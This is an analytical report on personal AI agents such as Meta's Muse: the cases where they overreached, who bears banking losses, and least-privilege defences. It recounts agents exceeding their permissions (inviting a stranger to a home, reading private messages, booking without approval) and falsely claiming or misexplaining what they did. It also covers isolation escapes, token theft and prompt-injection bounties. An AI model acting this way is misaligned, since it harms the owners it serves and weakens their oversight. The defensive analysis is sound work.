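An owner may also regret an instruction that the agent followed correctly. For example, someone might ask for the cheapest car and then find that their luggage doesn't fit. A considerate assistant might have mentioned the luggage, but failing to mention it isn't an unauthorised action.

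These categories are hard to tell apart when an instruction is vague. If the owner writes "get the price down however you can", the agent might apply for a credit card in the owner's name because cardholders get a discount. The instruction literally allows this, but most owners would be appalled. Whether it counts as overreach, a misreading or an instruction the owner regrets depends on how much the agent should have understood without being told.

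### The keyboard sale

The best-documented Muse case, Matt Robb's keyboard sale, falls in this blurred area. Robb made it public in late September by posting screenshots on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that the screenshots showed Muse had given out his address and arranged a pickup. The Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that Muse agreed to a bad price and that the buyer drove half an hour to get there. Robb was out when the buyer arrived, but *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse replied from his account, "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer eventually left without the keyboard.

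David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs promised to investigate and said that in similar reports, Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. The review of Robb's case found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*. Robb said Meta told him that his standing permission for Marketplace messages covered a reply template that included the address. He also said Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer.

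The story began as one person's account but now has better support. The Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange, and Meta reportedly disputes that Muse broke its privacy controls, but not that Muse invited the buyer.

Meta and Robb can both be right, because Muse could stay within its settings and still do something its owner hadn't agreed to. In *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, Arntz (2026), who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, warns that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its owner to a meeting.

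The agent's actions in this episode also belong in different categories. Sharing the address was close to following an instruction that Robb regretted, since he had entered it as the pickup location and approved automatic replies. Arranging a visit without checking that he would be home looks more like overreach. The reply "Yep, I'm here!" was false, regardless of what permissions Robb had given the agent.

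### The columnist's messages

In another case, which is still unresolved, columnist Jason Aten reported in the business magazine *Inc.* that Muse had read private messages in the Messages app on a Mac without being asked to. Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, responded that the company did not believe Muse had done this without the user's consent.

Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, describes trying to reproduce the problem with test code in another Mac app. The operating system wouldn't let the app open the Messages database without Full Disk Access, a permission the owner has to grant. Reece then tried to reach the database by controlling a second app, but that brought up a confirmation request, which Aten would have noticed. Reece is fairly confident that Muse doesn't read the database without permission, but couldn't determine what had happened on Aten's computer.

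Muse may not have needed the database to read Aten's messages. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published in November, described tests with the encrypted messaging service Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group. In the tests, Muse used an Apple laptop's accessibility and screenshot tools to retrieve the text of Signal messages. It could have read Aten's messages the same way, using permissions Aten had granted it to operate the Mac. If so, Aten would be right that nobody asked Muse to read the messages, and Meta would be right that Muse had permission to see the screen. But nobody has shown that this happened, and the claim that Muse acted without permission still rests on Aten's account.

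### Problems found by Meta's employees

Paul also reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. In one, an employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, although she had never knowingly given it access to other apps. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones.

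Meta disputes this. A spokesperson said that Android users have to opt in to notification access and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*). The different versions might explain the disagreement.

The Reuters tests confirmed that Muse could use the notification permission to read Signal messages on an Android phone, bypassing the connector that owners are supposed to use to link their apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so the tests don't measure how often it does so unasked.

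Other employees received messages about orders they hadn't placed, a childcare request they hadn't made and bank balances that weren't theirs. Some feared that Muse was mixing up people's accounts. Meta's spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Paul that many of these messages were hallucinations, meaning the model had made them up, and that Meta had already addressed them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real. If Muse made them up, that was an alarming mistake but not overreach, because it hadn't entered anyone's account. Real balances would mean Meta had a data leak, a more serious problem.

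*'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told employees that Muse appeared to be hallucinating messages in response to built-in prompts that push it to engage its users between sessions. Unprompted messages help make Muse seem like an attentive assistant, so by this explanation a human-like feature may have caused the fault.

In the clearest example of overreach in the posts, one employee wrote that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. That post is the only source for the story. According to Meta's launch statement, Muse waits for approval before actions such as purchases. The approval check may have failed or been missing from a test version, or the employee may have approved the booking without realising it. Roberts described the examples in the Reuters investigation as "isolated incidents".

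The claim with the weakest evidence is that Muse sent unsolicited emails and tried to sabotage another app its user was building. The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026) mentions this in one sentence and doesn't identify the user, cite the original report or include a response from Meta. The part about emails is at least plausible, because Bhatia described Instinct sending an email before it had final approval.

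### How often agents overreach

These incidents can't show how often Muse overreaches. Employees use the feedback group to flag problems, so it contains little about the tasks that went well. Some owners will also never notice what their agents did.

Even a low rate of overreach could produce many incidents. The figures for accounts and daily use from Meta's October earnings call imply at least 2.5 million daily users. If 2.5 million people each had Muse take one action with real consequences a day, and it overreached in one of every 100,000 actions, there would be 25 incidents a day.

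The rate also depends on how researchers define overreach. The keyboard sale would not count if they compared it with Robb's settings, but it would if they asked him what he had agreed to. Singleton's statement about earlier reports seems to define overreach by the settings, which would let a company truthfully report almost none even if its customers were regularly surprised.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure this problem. The researchers gave agents 144 tasks with instructions that left out something important, such as a limit the agent should respect. There was no attacker. One language model imitated the tools, and another judged whether the agent had done something risky. Even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. This figure is a poor guide to Muse or Dots, because the models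 are now three years old and the researchers deliberately chose tasks where a lot could go wrong. They also counted plain mistakes as failures, not just overreach.

Researchers could test today's agents better by asking owners in advance which actions they would accept, then comparing the answers with what the agent did. If researchers asked only afterwards, owners who regretted an instruction might say they had never given it.

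### Expecting a human assistant's tact

Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone "your keys and a to-do list". People who give their keys to another person leave many limits unstated. A house-sitter with a key to every room knows not to read the owner's diary. A human assistant selling a keyboard would probably know to ask the owner before agreeing to a stranger's late-night visit.

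Human-like design could lead owners to expect human tact from an agent, and so to leave out limits they would have spelled out for a plainer program. Arntz advises owners not to assume that an agent will understand their intentions or "apply sensible limits automatically".

The idea that human-like design encourages this assumption is an inference, not an experimental finding. Robb's surprise is consistent with it, but people also misunderstand the permissions of ordinary phone apps, which have no persona. The proposed trial with a furry agent and a plain one could test the idea if researchers also asked owners which actions they thought each permission covered. If owners of the furry agent more often assumed that it would check with them before inviting a stranger, the persona would be contributing to the misunderstanding.

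Human-like conversation could also hide overreach after it happens. An owner who notices something odd can ask the agent to explain, as they would a person. But when Aten's messages turned up, Muse gave an explanation about reading notifications that Reece says it had hallucinated. A fluent answer can satisfy an owner who ought to keep looking. An action log written automatically by ordinary software would be better evidence.

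### Whether better models will solve the problem

Developers can reasonably reply that better models misread their owners' intentions less often. A more capable model should be able to infer more of what an owner leaves unsaid, and companies can train it to ask when it is unsure. A later version of Muse might well have asked Robb whether he would be home.

But a more capable agent would probably also find more ways to do what it shouldn't. When Muse had no connector for Signal, it found another way to read the messages. Paul notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed cases where their agents unexpectedly hacked other companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that "no lab has solved alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

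Total losses can grow even if errors become rarer. An owner's expected yearly loss from overreach is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, multiplied by the chance that an action is overreach and by the average cost when it is. Suppose an agent that only handles email takes 1,000 actions a year, overreaches in 1% of them and costs its owner $5 each time. The expected loss is $50. A better model overreaches only 0.1% of the time, so the owner also gives it a payment card and more to do. It now takes 5,000 actions a year, and each case of overreach costs $200 on average. The expected loss is now $1,000, 20 times as much.

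These figures are invented. With the original access and workload, the better model would have reduced the expected loss to $5. The danger comes from granting much wider access because the error rate is lower, especially access to something like a bank account, where one error can be very expensive. An owner who rarely sees errors may also stop checking for them. The extra access might still be worthwhile if the agent saves the owner more than it loses.

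Mark Zuckerberg has argued that companies already have good reasons to make their agents safe, because they want to earn customers' trust and avoid legal risk. But as Paul points out, Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, which may weaken the legal reason.

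## Agents that log in as the customer, and who bears the loss

Meta's terms hold users responsible for what Muse does, and in November 2026 several American banks adopted similar terms for customers who let agents into their accounts. If an agent sends $900 to the wrong person, the agent's maker and the bank may both refuse to cover the owner's loss. The outcome depends largely on whether the agent logged in as itself or as the customer.

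### What a bank can know about an agent

A bank managing an agent has to know who is acting, what limits apply, and how to stop the agent without locking out the customer. The bank has this information when the customer gives the agent delegated access, but not when the agent logs in with the customer's own credentials.

| | Delegated access | Credential sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | A named application working for the customer | Apparently the customer |
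| Limits the bank can enforce | Those on the consent screen | Only those that apply to the customer |
| How to stop the agent alone | Cancel its access token | No direct way: a new password locks out everyone who used the old one |

An owner can also set limits in conversation with the agent, but the bank never learns of them. If a customer gives an agent a bank password and tells it only to check the balance, the bank still receives a valid login for an account that can send transfers. Nothing on the bank's side limits the agent to checking the balance.

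Delegated access also gives the customer a named company to hold responsible. Under Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions*, the company that receives a customer's data is solely responsible for keeping it private and secure, and Wells Fargo accepts no liability for that company's services.

A bank may struggle to tell an agent using a password the customer has shared from a thief who has stolen one. Besides checking the password, banks look for unusual devices, locations and behaviour. An agent in the cloud may log in from a data centre at three in the morning and add a new payee within seconds, as a thief might. The bank risks frustrating a customer who wanted a bill paid if it blocks the login, or letting a thief empty the account if it doesn't.

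One-time codes once helped distinguish the customer from a thief, because a thief with only the password couldn't supply one. They help less when agents such as Instinct can read the codes. An agent in the owner's browser also doesn't show up as an unusual device or location.

### What the banks reported in October 2026

Several large institutions announced restrictions on AI agents within about a week. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents move money or pay bills, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). On 14 October Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to deposits while it worked out who is liable for payments that agents authorise. The bank believes a person should approve any money leaving an account, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing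 accounts* (2026). Citi said it doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions in them. The brokerage Charles Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), so at least some agents are recognisable.

On 22 October, the Axios journalist Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that major banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally given the agents permission and login details, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of their owners' instructions. One bank executive admitted struggling to tell whether an agent had a customer's authority or had "gone rogue".

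The claim that agents acted independently should be treated with caution, because a bank sees what an agent does but not what its owner asked for. An agent that phones a call centre about a fee may be acting without instructions, or its owner may have told it to get the fee refunded. Mills relied mainly on unnamed sources and gave no count of cases. As EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) points out, the report didn't identify which banks knew of unauthorised access, and Reuters had not confirmed the report.

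Mills's sources said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both statements can be true, because the bank could have blocked agents as a precaution, or blocked agents that customers sent, without having seen one act on its own. It may also have failed to recognise rogue agents on its platforms. Other banks told Mills they were unable to identify them.

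Most banks already allow outside agents read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see balances and transactions but can't move money, much like the budgeting apps that banks have accepted for years. This prevents unwanted transfers but doesn't protect the customer's privacy, because the agent can still read years of spending.

The restrictions tightened over the following weeks. *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* (Collins, 2026) reported the bank's warning on 28 October. According to *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026), in late October JPMorgan blocked outside AI that used customers' login details, and PNC later restricted transfers and payments by agents it had not authorised. Amazon has blocked purchases through Muse, and United Airlines plans to limit ticket purchases by AI.

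### Who pays under American law

In the United States, Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and governs most disputes over electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. A disputed transfer raises these questions in turn:

1. **Does the regulation apply?** It covers online transfers and debit card payments from a consumer's account. Credit cards come under a separate rule.
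2. **Who started the transfer?** It can be unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit, in the wording reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Part 205*.
3. **How did that person get in?** The transfer normally isn't unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the "access device". The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, defines this as a card, code or other means of access to the account, so a banking password qualifies.
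4. **Had the consumer told the bank to stop?** Once the consumer notifies the bank that transfers by that person are no longer authorised, the exception in step 3 ends.
5. **If the transfer was unauthorised, how much can the consumer lose?** Someone who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and it can disappear for transfers that occur more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one.

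In step 5, the bank can't use the consumer's carelessness as a reason to increase their share of the loss, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. In step 3, however, a consumer who gives away a password can lose all protection.

Suppose a customer gives a relative a banking password to pay a $90 electricity bill, and the relative sends $900 to a friend instead. Under the regulation's official interpretation, a consumer who gives someone access and authority is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority, so the customer loses $900. If a thief had stolen the password and sent the same amount, a customer who promptly reported it would lose no more than $50.

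Lawyers disagree more about the legal reasoning for AI agents than about the likely result. Mondaq's legal commentary *Authorizing Agentic Payments* describes it as largely settled that customers, rather than their banks, bear the loss when they share their login with a person or an AI, unless they had already told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security rules. But the regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither.

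That wording could be read to treat the company that runs the agent as the person to whom the customer gave the password, or to treat the agent as merely a tool the customer used to start the transfer. Either reading puts the loss on the customer. A customer could reply that software isn't a person, so the exception for people who receive a password doesn't apply. But the customer would then have to name some other person who started the transfer, and there may not be one if the agent simply went beyond its instructions.

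The customer has a better argument if an attacker hijacked the agent. The attacker is a person who had no authority and never received the password from the customer. The bank could answer that the transfer came through an agent the customer had given the password to. The hijack could also be hard to prove, since the bank's records may show only a normal login and a valid request. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

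The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill, would have limited the exception to cases where a "natural person" received the means of access, according to a summary by Alston & Bird (2024). An agent's maker is an organisation, so giving the maker a password would no longer have triggered the exception. The customer would still have faced the argument that the agent was only a tool.

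### What the banks' new terms add

Wells Fargo's new terms, which took effect on 24 November, treat an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Wells Fargo's New Rule*). The Korea Daily reports that this applies even when the agent misunderstands its owner or exceeds its limits, and that the bank accepts no duty to check. Citi's revised terms even make customers responsible when someone hacks their agent, according to 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*.

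A bank's terms can't take away protection that Regulation E provides, and Wells Fargo's terms make an exception for consumer protection laws. The terms therefore matter most where the law is unclear. They may also discourage customers from making claims they could have won, particularly after a hijacking.

PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that the state was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting liability for AI agent losses to customers. The inquiry hasn't yet produced a finding.

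PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, wants AI developers to pay for accidents their agents cause, and compared tech companies handling people's money to children with a new toy. A developer is better placed than a customer to fix a faulty agent, and can spread the cost of rare losses across millions of users. Banks can also help prevent losses by detecting suspicious transfers and offering safer connections. If customers bear every loss, developers and banks have less financial reason to take these precautions.

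How an agent pays could affect its maker's duties. Regulation E also treats a company as a financial institution if it issues an access device and agrees to provide electronic transfers, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A maker that gave customers its own payment account or card might therefore take on some of a bank's obligations, though one that only stores the customer's existing password probably wouldn't.

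### The position in the EU and the UK

European law treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 normally require a bank to refund a payment the customer didn't authorise. A record that someone used the correct credentials doesn't by itself prove consent. A customer whose agent paid the wrong person therefore has more grounds to argue for a refund than under the American exception.

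Carelessness matters more, however. Customers must take reasonable steps to protect their credentials, and those who fail through gross negligence can bear the whole loss. A bank might argue that typing a banking password into an agent is grossly negligent, particularly if it had warned against this, and the customer might reply that the agent was a popular product from a well-known company. Neither law mentions AI agents, so the outcome would depend on how a court or ombudsman applied the general test.

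Both systems also require strong customer authentication for most online payments, meaning two independent kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. The proof must usually be tied to the amount and the recipient, so a customer who personally approves $90 for the electricity company hasn't approved $900 for a stranger. If the bank fails to require this check, the customer normally pays nothing unless they acted fraudulently. Disputes are therefore more likely where the agent could complete the check itself.

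European law also lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent, and a bank can't refuse them merely because it would prefer customers to use its own app. An agent's maker could get a licence or work with a company that has one. The bank would then know which company had sent the request.

### Whether banks should block agents

Banks have a strong case for blocking agents that use customers' passwords. They generally have to refund thefts, and they can't reliably tell a customer's agent from a thief. Bank of America also wants to avoid leaving customers unable to trace money that an agent has moved. A block at least encourages agent makers to seek proper connections. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, notes that some of the banks involved are helping to design an official way for Meta's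 agent to connect.

One argument against blocking agents is that customers have a right to choose who helps them. Someone who finds a bank's website difficult may rely on an agent the way another person relies on a relative. Agents could also help people avoid fees and find better interest rates. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument for shopping, saying that a ban on Perplexity's agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

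Banks also have money at stake. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. A customer with $10,000 in an account that pays nothing could earn $400 a year at 4% interest, and an agent might move the money without the customer having to compare accounts. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own tool for moving spare cash, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley.

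Those products don't prove that security is a pretext, because a bank can test and supervise its own software in ways it can't supervise Muse. Better evidence will come from how banks treat agents that use delegated access, accept payment limits and pass a security review. If banks still restrict those agents to reading balances while their own tools move money, the commercial explanation will be more convincing. Bank of America is working with agent makers on liability, which suggests that it may be willing to let agents do more than read balances.

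### Rules on access to financial data

American law may give customers a limited right to share data with an agent. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, entitles consumers to information about their accounts. In 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have made banks share this information free of charge with companies the customer had authorised. Banks challenged the rule in court, and in 2025 the CFPB reopened it. The bureau asked, among other things, who may act as a consumer's representative. The answer could determine whether an agent's maker qualifies.

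In early August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a new CFPB proposal (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). The bureau was moving to lift the ban on banks charging other companies for data (PYMNTS, 2026, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the fees worked (Berry, 14 August 2026, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*).

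High fees for delegated access could weaken security, because some agent makers may ask customers for passwords instead, unless banks can reliably block them. Even a generous rule wouldn't settle the argument over payments, because Section 1033 concerns information. A bank could comply by letting an agent read an account and still refuse to let it send money.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

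Amazon sued Perplexity under computer crime law in November 2025 to keep an AI agent out of its customers' accounts. The agent was built into Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and could shop on Amazon. A district court temporarily barred it from Amazon accounts in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, overturned that order on 4 August.

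The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation, and Amazon had to show that Perplexity did so. In *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Rijo (2026) explains how the design of Perplexity's Comet browser affected the ruling. Comet runs on the customer's own computer and requests Amazon's pages itself. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step but never connect directly to Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the agent is a tool and that the customer accesses Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

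Perplexity had compared the agent to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that the agent does far more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. The court didn't decide which comparison was better. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, in a petition that called the tool "uniquely reckless" and was covered by Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case has gone back to the district court.

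The ruling may not protect agents such as Muse and Dots when they use a browser in their maker's data centre. The company's own computer then connects to the website, so a court could more easily find that the company accessed it. Retail Insight Network reports that the Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the facts before it and set no general rule on agents or on liability in other areas of law.

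The court's reasoning could also hurt customers if other courts apply it to payments. If the customer is the one accessing Amazon when an agent shops there, the customer may also be the one sending money when an agent uses a banking app. Customers would then have more freedom to choose an agent, but would find it harder to recover money the agent loses.

The decision doesn't require websites to admit agents either. Amazon can still set rules in its terms of service and use technical blocks. A bank can do the same, even if a court would treat the customer's agent as just a tool.

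## Least privilege and keeping passwords away from the agent

Owners can't count on a bank or an agent's maker to cover a loss, but they can limit its size by giving the agent less access. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the general rule, the principle of least privilege, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder valued the rule mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, since fewer programs could have been responsible.

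Least privilege means giving a personal agent only the access it needs. An owner would have to add and remove permissions all day to follow this rule strictly, so all practical methods approximate it.

Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, told The News International that early adopters should "start narrow", granting the minimum access and expanding it only as the agent earns trust. Granting the minimum follows the principle of least privilege. Expanding access with trust is riskier, because a good record on routine tasks is weak evidence that an agent can resist an attack. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's rule, even a perfectly trustworthy agent gets more access only when a task requires it.

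### Ways to narrow an agent's access

Owners can often give an agent read-only access. A service attaches a list of named permissions, called scopes, to each access token. Gmail has separate scopes for reading and sending mail, so someone who only wants summaries can withhold permission to send. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends read-only access where possible and only the tools the agent needs. An agent with read-only access can still leak mail if it also has a web browser.

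Access can also expire. Access tokens often last only about an hour, but many services also issue a refresh token, which the agent's software uses to get new access tokens without asking the owner again. This can keep the connection open for months. An expiry date is therefore useful to the owner only if it ends the whole connection, for instance when a trip is over or after 30 days without use.

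Separate accounts, which Malnick and Dash recommended for OpenClaw, work even with services that offer no suitable scopes. The agent gets its own email address, and the owner forwards whatever it needs. A separate bank account holding $200 limits the loss to $200, provided it has no overdraft or automatic top-up. But an agent that sees only forwarded mail can't point out an important message that its owner has missed.

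Spending caps limit the damage without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. They need to cover total spending as well as each purchase, since an agent with only a $50 limit per purchase could spend $1,000 in 20 purchases. The Isle of Man centre also advises capping how often an agent can use its tools or retry a failed step. An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large computing bill, and an attacker might cause such a loop deliberately.

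Granting access task by task comes closest to least privilege. The agent starts each job with no access, receives only what the job needs and loses it at the end. This is also the most tiring method for the owner, who has to consider new requests for every job.

### Narrowing the car rental

The agent in the car-rental example could reach 15 accounts. Some sensible restrictions hardly reduce that number.

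| Access the agent has | Accounts it can reach |
|---|---|
| Everything the owner first granted | 15 |
| The same, but with read-only mail | 15 |
| Full inbox, browser signed in only to the rental company | 13 or 14 |
| Inbox without reset links or login codes, browser unchanged | 7 |
| Forwarded flight confirmation, browser unchanged | 6 |
| Forwarded confirmation, browser signed in only to the rental company | 1 |
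| Forwarded confirmation, booking made without an account | 0 |

Read-only access to email stops the agent from writing to people as the owner. But the agent can still request a password reset from a website and read the link that arrives, so it can get into just as many accounts. For the same reason, signing the browser out of five accounts only lowers the total to 13 if the agent can also reset the rental account's password through the inbox, and to 14 if it can't.

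Filtering the inbox limits the agent's access much more. Muse's email connector removes one-time codes, password-reset links and login links, according to *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (UncoverAlpha, 2026), an investor newsletter that summarises Meta's technical description of Muse. If such a filter caught all these messages, the agent could reach only the inbox and the six accounts in the browser, unless the browser was also signed in to the owner's webmail.

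For payment, the owner could replace the saved card with a one-time number that works only at the rental company, on that day, and for up to $320. This would cut the possible loss on the card from $5,000 to $320. The owner would still need an ordinary card for the deposit that rental companies usually take at the counter.

Even an agent that can reach only the rental account has more access than it needs. It can look up past trips or cancel another booking, because few websites let a customer give permission to make one booking and nothing else. Sullivan avoided this problem when renting a car through an agent by not giving it access to an Avis account. Booking without an account might mean missing out on a few loyalty points.

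### How Muse uses a password it can't see

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with an account. A surrogate credential is a stand-in value that keeps the agent from learning the real credential. The agent uses the stand-in, and a separate component supplies the real credential when a service needs it.

Muse is the most fully documented of the consumer products. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system to assume that the agent may be under attack. Meta's account and UncoverAlpha's summary together suggest that Muse would fetch a flight confirmation from Gmail roughly as follows.

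1. Muse runs in a closed-off section, or cell, of a virtual computer that Meta reserves for one owner. Even full administrator rights inside the cell give no such rights over the rest of the machine.
2. When the owner connects Gmail, a credential service outside the cell stores the real access token. The software inside the cell receives only a surrogate.
3. Muse writes a request for the message and attaches the surrogate.
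4. The Sentinel, a second agent that runs outside the cell, checks where the request is going and what it contains. It can allow the request, refuse it or ask the owner.
5. If the Sentinel allows the request, the system replaces the surrogate with the real token as the request leaves the machine.
6. Gmail receives a valid token and returns the message. The message enters the cell, but the token never does.

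For websites that require a password, the credential service keeps the username and password and enters them in the login form when Muse needs to sign in. Muse sees a simplified outline of the page, similar to the one a screen reader uses, and can't run its own code there, because otherwise it might be able to read the password from the form. Meta says the same protection covers passwords that owners type into Muse's browser themselves.

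Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that a system should check every attempt to use a protected resource, a principle they called complete mediation. The Sentinel applies this to everything Muse sends out. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) reports that the Sentinel looks for an existing policy that permits the action and asks the owner if there is none.

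To avoid asking for approval too often, Meta tracks which of Muse's tools have handled personal data. Each tool starts "clean" and becomes "tainted" as soon as it reads personal data. The Sentinel can automatically allow low-risk requests from clean tools, while requests from tainted ones go through the approval process. This rule targets two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, private data and a way to send it out. A request from a tainted tool may still be harmless, since most useful errands involve personal data.

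With this design, an attacker who persuaded Muse to reveal its Gmail credential would get only the surrogate. In Kirk and Daly's tests, by contrast, OpenClaw agents could read real secrets from a configuration file.

OpenClaw now has stand-ins too, but with weaker separation. Its optional network filter inserts a protected credential only in requests to the services it is meant for, so a stand-in sent anywhere else is useless. However, OpenClaw's documentation warns that the real credentials for language models remain in the memory of the program that handles the stand-ins. Any password left in an ordinary file is also unprotected. The documentation adds that the filter doesn't protect other private information. The same is true of stand-ins in general, since an agent can read a person's Gmail messages without ever seeing the token that gives it access.

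### Meta's bug bounty and the first flaws

Meta pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses in Muse. On launch day it opened the previously private programme to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000 for a valid report. A successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. Meta's general reward list has the same maximum for taking over an account, so the company appears to consider a hijacked agent about as serious as a stolen account.

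Other terms come from the programme's general rules, which predate Muse. The minimum reward is $500, and Meta bases the amount on the greatest security impact it finds in its own investigation. Meta promises not to take legal action over accidental or good-faith violations. According to Meta's *Payout guidelines*, researchers lose any payment they don't claim within six months.

The general rules also exclude social engineering and most flaws in other companies' apps and websites, according to Meta's list of exclusions. Both exclusions fit a personal agent poorly, because prompt injection is often a kind of social engineering aimed at software, and Muse does much of its work on other companies' websites. The specific reward for prompt injection settles part of the first problem, but researchers may still not know whether they would be paid for an attack that uses the agent to deceive its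 owner.

Known flaws reveal more about the product's safety than high rewards, which show only that Meta wants reports. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) describes a weakness that could have let a Muse user access sensitive internal databases at Meta. A VM escape is a way to break out of a virtual machine, so this flaw affected the isolation that the rest of the design depends on. Meta fixed it before the public could use Muse.

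The next flaw let attackers bypass the credential store. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, disclosed that malicious software already running on an owner's Mac could capture the token that controls Muse. *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the Mac app within a day.

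The attack required malware on the Mac, which greatly limits who was at risk, though the malware needed no special permissions. An attacker with the control token doesn't need the owner's Gmail password, because the agent can already read the mail. So protecting the credentials inside the machine isn't enough if the credential that controls the agent is easier to steal.

A third case is harder to assess. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), a software developer describes asking Muse to collect all the files it could see and send them to a connected Google Drive. Muse sent 6.8 gigabytes, including Meta's internal documentation, logs of the agent's work and some SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. James didn't find out whether the keys worked and didn't break out of the cell. The export shows that sensitive-looking material could leave through an ordinary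 conversation and an approved connection, despite the Sentinel. It doesn't show that one owner can read another's data, because the files came from James's own Muse.

### Password managers and one-time card numbers

Owners can also keep their passwords with a company other than the agent's maker. On 22 October 2026, 1Password opened its password manager to agents including Muse, Dots and Grok. Dent (2026), in *1Password will let you hand your data security over*, presented this as a convenience for people willing to let AI book or buy things for them. A year earlier, 1Password had introduced Secure Agentic Autofill for agents that work in a remote browser. The agent requests a login, the owner approves the request on their own device, and 1Password fills in the form over an encrypted connection without showing the password to the language model.

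This arrangement is more secure than typing passwords into a chat, and it lets the owner choose which logins to make available. But once 1Password has filled in a password, the agent can do whatever the website allows the owner to do. Easier logins might also lead owners to connect more accounts, so the agent could gain more access overall even if each account is safer.

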